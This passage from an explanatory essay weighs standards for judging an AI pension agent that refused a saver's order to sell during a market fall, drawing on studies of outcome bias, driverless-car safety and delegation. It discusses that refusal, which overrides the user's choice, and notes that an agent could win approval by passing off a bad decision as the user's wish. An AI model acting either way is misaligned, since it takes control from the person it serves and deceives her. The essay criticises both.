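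It is not very good evidence, though, because people judge decisions by their results. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described a surgeon's decision to operate and asked participants to rate it. Participants rated the decision higher when the patient survived than when he died, even though the surgeon had known the same facts in both cases. If markets recover after 70% of falls, a saver who judges this way will praise an agent for holding after those falls and blame it for the same decision after the other 30%.

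People may also endorse decisions they never made. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked participants which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only about a quarter of the swaps, and when they missed one, they often gave reasons for preferring the face they had just rejected. An AI agent could therefore win approval for a bad decision just by presenting it as what the user had wanted. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warn that a system trying to satisfy people's preferences may instead change those preferences.

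A tester can reduce these problems by asking for the person's verdict before the result is known, and again later. Comparing people whose agents made opposite decisions would also help. If savers whose agents sold are as pleased as savers whose agents held, the tester can't tell from their approval which decision was better.

### What a good assistant would do

All of these standards struggle when a person's preferences conflict, change or do not exist. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to judge an AI system by the norms of its role, which can still give guidance in such cases. A system with one narrow task would follow the norms for that task. A general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant, which they describe in some detail:

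- It does not assume that it knows what the person wants, and does not carry her preferences over from one situation to another without good reason.
- When two options are hard to compare, it helps her make an informed choice and does not pretend to know which is better.
- It respects her deeper values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and leaves her free to change them.
- It respects other people's values too, and may refuse to help her harm someone.

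They add that developers already use such norms more than they admit. When human raters compare a model's answers, they usually judge which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless, not which one they would like to receive. A role norm also lets a tester judge the agent by what it did and what it knew at the time, so luck and hindsight need not affect the result.

The weakness of this standard is that the people who write the norms have biases and interests too. People tend to blame someone more for causing harm than for failing to prevent it. A company worried about blame might therefore define a good pension agent as one that does nothing when in doubt, even when that costs customers more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in the role to agree on the norms, and accept that they cannot supply a final list themselves. To rely on such an agreement, we would need evidence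 that the people affected understood what they would lose under each norm.

Role norms can also conflict. The assistant should respect the saver's autonomy, and her deeper values may take priority over her immediate request. If she orders a sale that threatens the secure retirement she has always wanted, the list does not rank the two norms.

### Should AI meet a stricter standard than people?

According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026), British law holds driverless cars to the same "careful and competent" standard as human drivers. The state enforces it differently, however. A person who passes one test can drive badly for years before anyone stops her, while a self-driving vehicle needs authorisation before it may drive itself and must keep meeting the standard afterwards.

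Many people want more than this. In 2019 Peng Liu and two colleagues surveyed 499 people in China and estimated that people would tolerate the risk from driverless cars as readily as the risk from human drivers only if the cars were four to five times as safe. Half the participants hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than the current one. Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) found similarly high demands in three studies with more than 4,500 participants. They attributed these demands partly to a general distrust of algorithms and partly to people's belief that they drive better than average. To drivers who believe this, a car that is only slightly safer than the average driver seems less safe than driving themselves.

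A stricter standard can lead to more deaths by delaying the introduction of driverless cars. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, modelled the effects of such a delay. In most of their scenarios, allowing driverless cars when they were 10% safer than the average human driver saved more lives over the following decades than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. The Department for Transport gives a similar reason for not going beyond "careful and competent", and adds that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard. It also cites a study which found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support, which might speed up adoption even as the wait for safer cars slows it.

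In 2018, the philosopher John Zerilli and three colleagues responded to the common objection that nobody can see why an algorithm reached its decision. They argued that human decisions have the same problem, because people don't know many of the causes of their own choices and give reasons that sound better than the truth. The judges in the war crimes experiment are a good example. Zerilli and colleagues concluded that we should ask an algorithm for the kind of explanation we accept from a person, which covers its aims and the information it relied on, rather than a full account of its inner workings.

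That seems right for a single decision, but a system that makes millions of decisions can fail in a way that individual people can't. Suppose 1,000 savers manage their own pensions, and each has an independent 10% chance of making a ruinous mistake. About 100 of them will make one, and the number will rarely fall outside the range from 70 to 130. Now suppose they all use the same agent, which has a 5% chance of making a mistake that ruins all 1,000 at once. The average number of ruined savers drops to 50, but a state that can support 100 ruined pensioners may be unable to support 1,000. If the mistake is to sell, the savers' combined sales could also push prices down further.

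Using several companies' models would help less than it seems if the models make the same mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

Accountability is another argument for holding AI to a stricter standard. A court can ban a reckless driver, and a regulator can strike off a dishonest adviser, but punishing a model achieves nothing. Even if a model made fewer errors, the remaining victims would have nobody to hold responsible unless the law named somebody. Mondaq's *Driverless Trucks And Vans* explains that under the Automated Vehicles Act, one organisation answers for the self-driving system, and a licensed operator oversees any journey on which nobody in the vehicle can take over.

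So the arguments from scale and accountability support extra requirements for whoever runs the system, such as a limit on how many customers one fault can affect and a rule that a company must pay for the damage. They don't justify rejecting an individual decision that is as good as a careful person's.

### When is it reasonable to delegate?

People who hire an adviser know that the adviser's interests differ a little from theirs, if only because of the fees. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask how large a difference a person can accept when she delegates to an AI system. They consider how accurate the system's beliefs are, how closely its aims match hers, and which options and problems it has access to (its reach).

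They begin with a person who would let the agent decide anything. For every menu of options A and every option a on it, she must expect the agent's pick to be at least as good as a:

E[u(agent's pick from A)] ≥ E[u(a)]

Here u is her own utility function, and she calculates the expectation from her own beliefs. Herrmann and colleagues prove that, if the range of possible decisions is rich enough, this condition requires near-perfect alignment. If she learned exactly what the agent believes and wants, she would have to adopt its ranking wherever she had a strict preference. Roughly, if they still disagreed about how to rank two options, one could construct a decision that she would rather make herself.

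Delegating one type of decision is much easier to justify, because the agent's better information can outweigh its different aims. In one example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it closed and get nothing. She always opens it, because the average is 2. Her agent, Bob, can first rule out one of the two values that are not in the box. But Bob's aims differ from Alice's. Half the time he values opening the box at 4 more than she does, and half the time at 3 less.

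| Who decides | What Alice gets on average |
|---|---|
| Alice | 2.00 |
| Bob, with his own aims | 1.92 |
| Bob, if he shared Alice's aims | 2.33 |

Alice gains 0.33 from Bob's information but loses 0.42 from his different aims, so she should decide for herself. If Bob valued opening the box at only half a unit more or less than Alice does, she should delegate to him despite the imperfect alignment, because he would make all the same decisions as a perfectly aligned Bob.

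An agent's reach can strengthen or weaken the case for delegating to it. A pension agent that can buy funds unavailable to the saver might be worth using even if its aims differ noticeably from hers. If it can also borrow money in her name, the same difference in aims could ruin her. The analysis assumes that the person and the agent both maximise expected utility, which Herrmann and colleagues admit is rarely true. They argue that delegating everything is a worse problem with real systems, because the aims of those systems are harder to see. A real saver would also struggle to estimate how accurate and well aligned her agent is.

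How much people want to delegate to AI is a separate question. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each respondent considered nine tasks, each from a different area of life, and said how much of each task an AI system should do if it could do all of it.

| Area of life | None of the task | The entire task |
|---|---|---|
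| Mental health and emotional support | 31.8% | 10.0% |
| Personal finance | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Travel | 10.4% | 21.1% |

Participants wanted to delegate more when they trusted the AI system or expected to save money, and less when they worried that their lives would become less fulfilling. None of the six standards accounts for that worry. A user might have good reason to write a letter to a friend herself even if an AI system could write a better one.

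Wheeler and colleagues also asked participants who wanted at least some help to describe how the system should work. The researchers emphasise how often people wanted the AI system to do much of the work while a person kept the final say, but only 8.8% of the comments contained an explicit request for review, approval or control. The true share is probably higher, since the researchers didn't ask about oversight directly. Most participants also already liked AI, so the general public may want to leave less to it.

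### The saver's order

The saver's agent made two decisions when the market fell. It judged that she should keep her shares, and it refused her order to sell them. The verdict on these decisions depends on which of the six standards is applied.

| Standard | Was it right to favour holding? | Was it right to refuse her order? |
|---|---|---|
| The average person | Probably, since few investors sell everything in a fall | The standard gives no answer |
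| A competent professional | Probably, if she is years from retirement and her shares are diversified | No, though an adviser would warn her first |
| Her own choice | No, if she still wants to sell | No, unless she had knowingly agreed to a block |
| Her informed preference | It depends on the odds and how much she minds losses | No, because the agent could inform her and ask again |
| Her later endorsement | She will probably say yes if the market recovers and no if it doesn't | The same |
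| The role of a good assistant | It should explain its view and admit its uncertainty | Probably not, once she has heard the explanation |

The average supports the agent only weakly, because many of the investors who kept their shares may not have been looking. The saver's informed preference depends on the odds. In the earlier example of shares that would rise or fall by £10, her dislike of losses meant she should hold only if the chance of a rise was above 69%. An agent will rarely know the odds that precisely, so it can't be sure a well-informed saver would agree with it.

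The best argument for refusing the saver's later order is her earlier one, given in a calm month, to hold through any fall. Medical law deals with a similar conflict. In England, a patient can refuse a treatment in advance in case she later becomes unable to decide, but she can withdraw the refusal while she is still able to decide. By analogy, the saver's later order should count, because fear does not make her unable to decide.

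She could still have chosen to bind herself. If she had agreed to a two-day delay on sales during a crash, knowing she would hate the delay when it came, an agent that waited two days would be carrying out her decision. A casual order to hold that doesn't mention what should happen if she changes her mind is weaker evidence that she wanted to be bound.

Trust law suggests how far an AI agent may go in refusing an instruction. In England, a beneficiary generally can't tell trustees how to invest, but an adult entitled to the whole of a trust can end it and take the property. Similarly, an agent might decline to make a trade it thinks disastrous, as long as the saver can dismiss it and sell the shares herself straight away. If its refusal locks her out of her account while prices fall, the agent has taken control of her pension.

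The agent should therefore have told her how often past falls continued, reminded her of what she said in the calm month, and asked what she was trying to avoid. If she mainly wanted to sleep, selling a third of the shares might have been enough. If she still wanted to sell everything after that, the agent should have sold, even if it was right about the market, unless it had evidence that she was not really making the decision. For example, a fraudster might have been on the phone telling her to move her money, or she might no longer have been able to understand what a sale would do.
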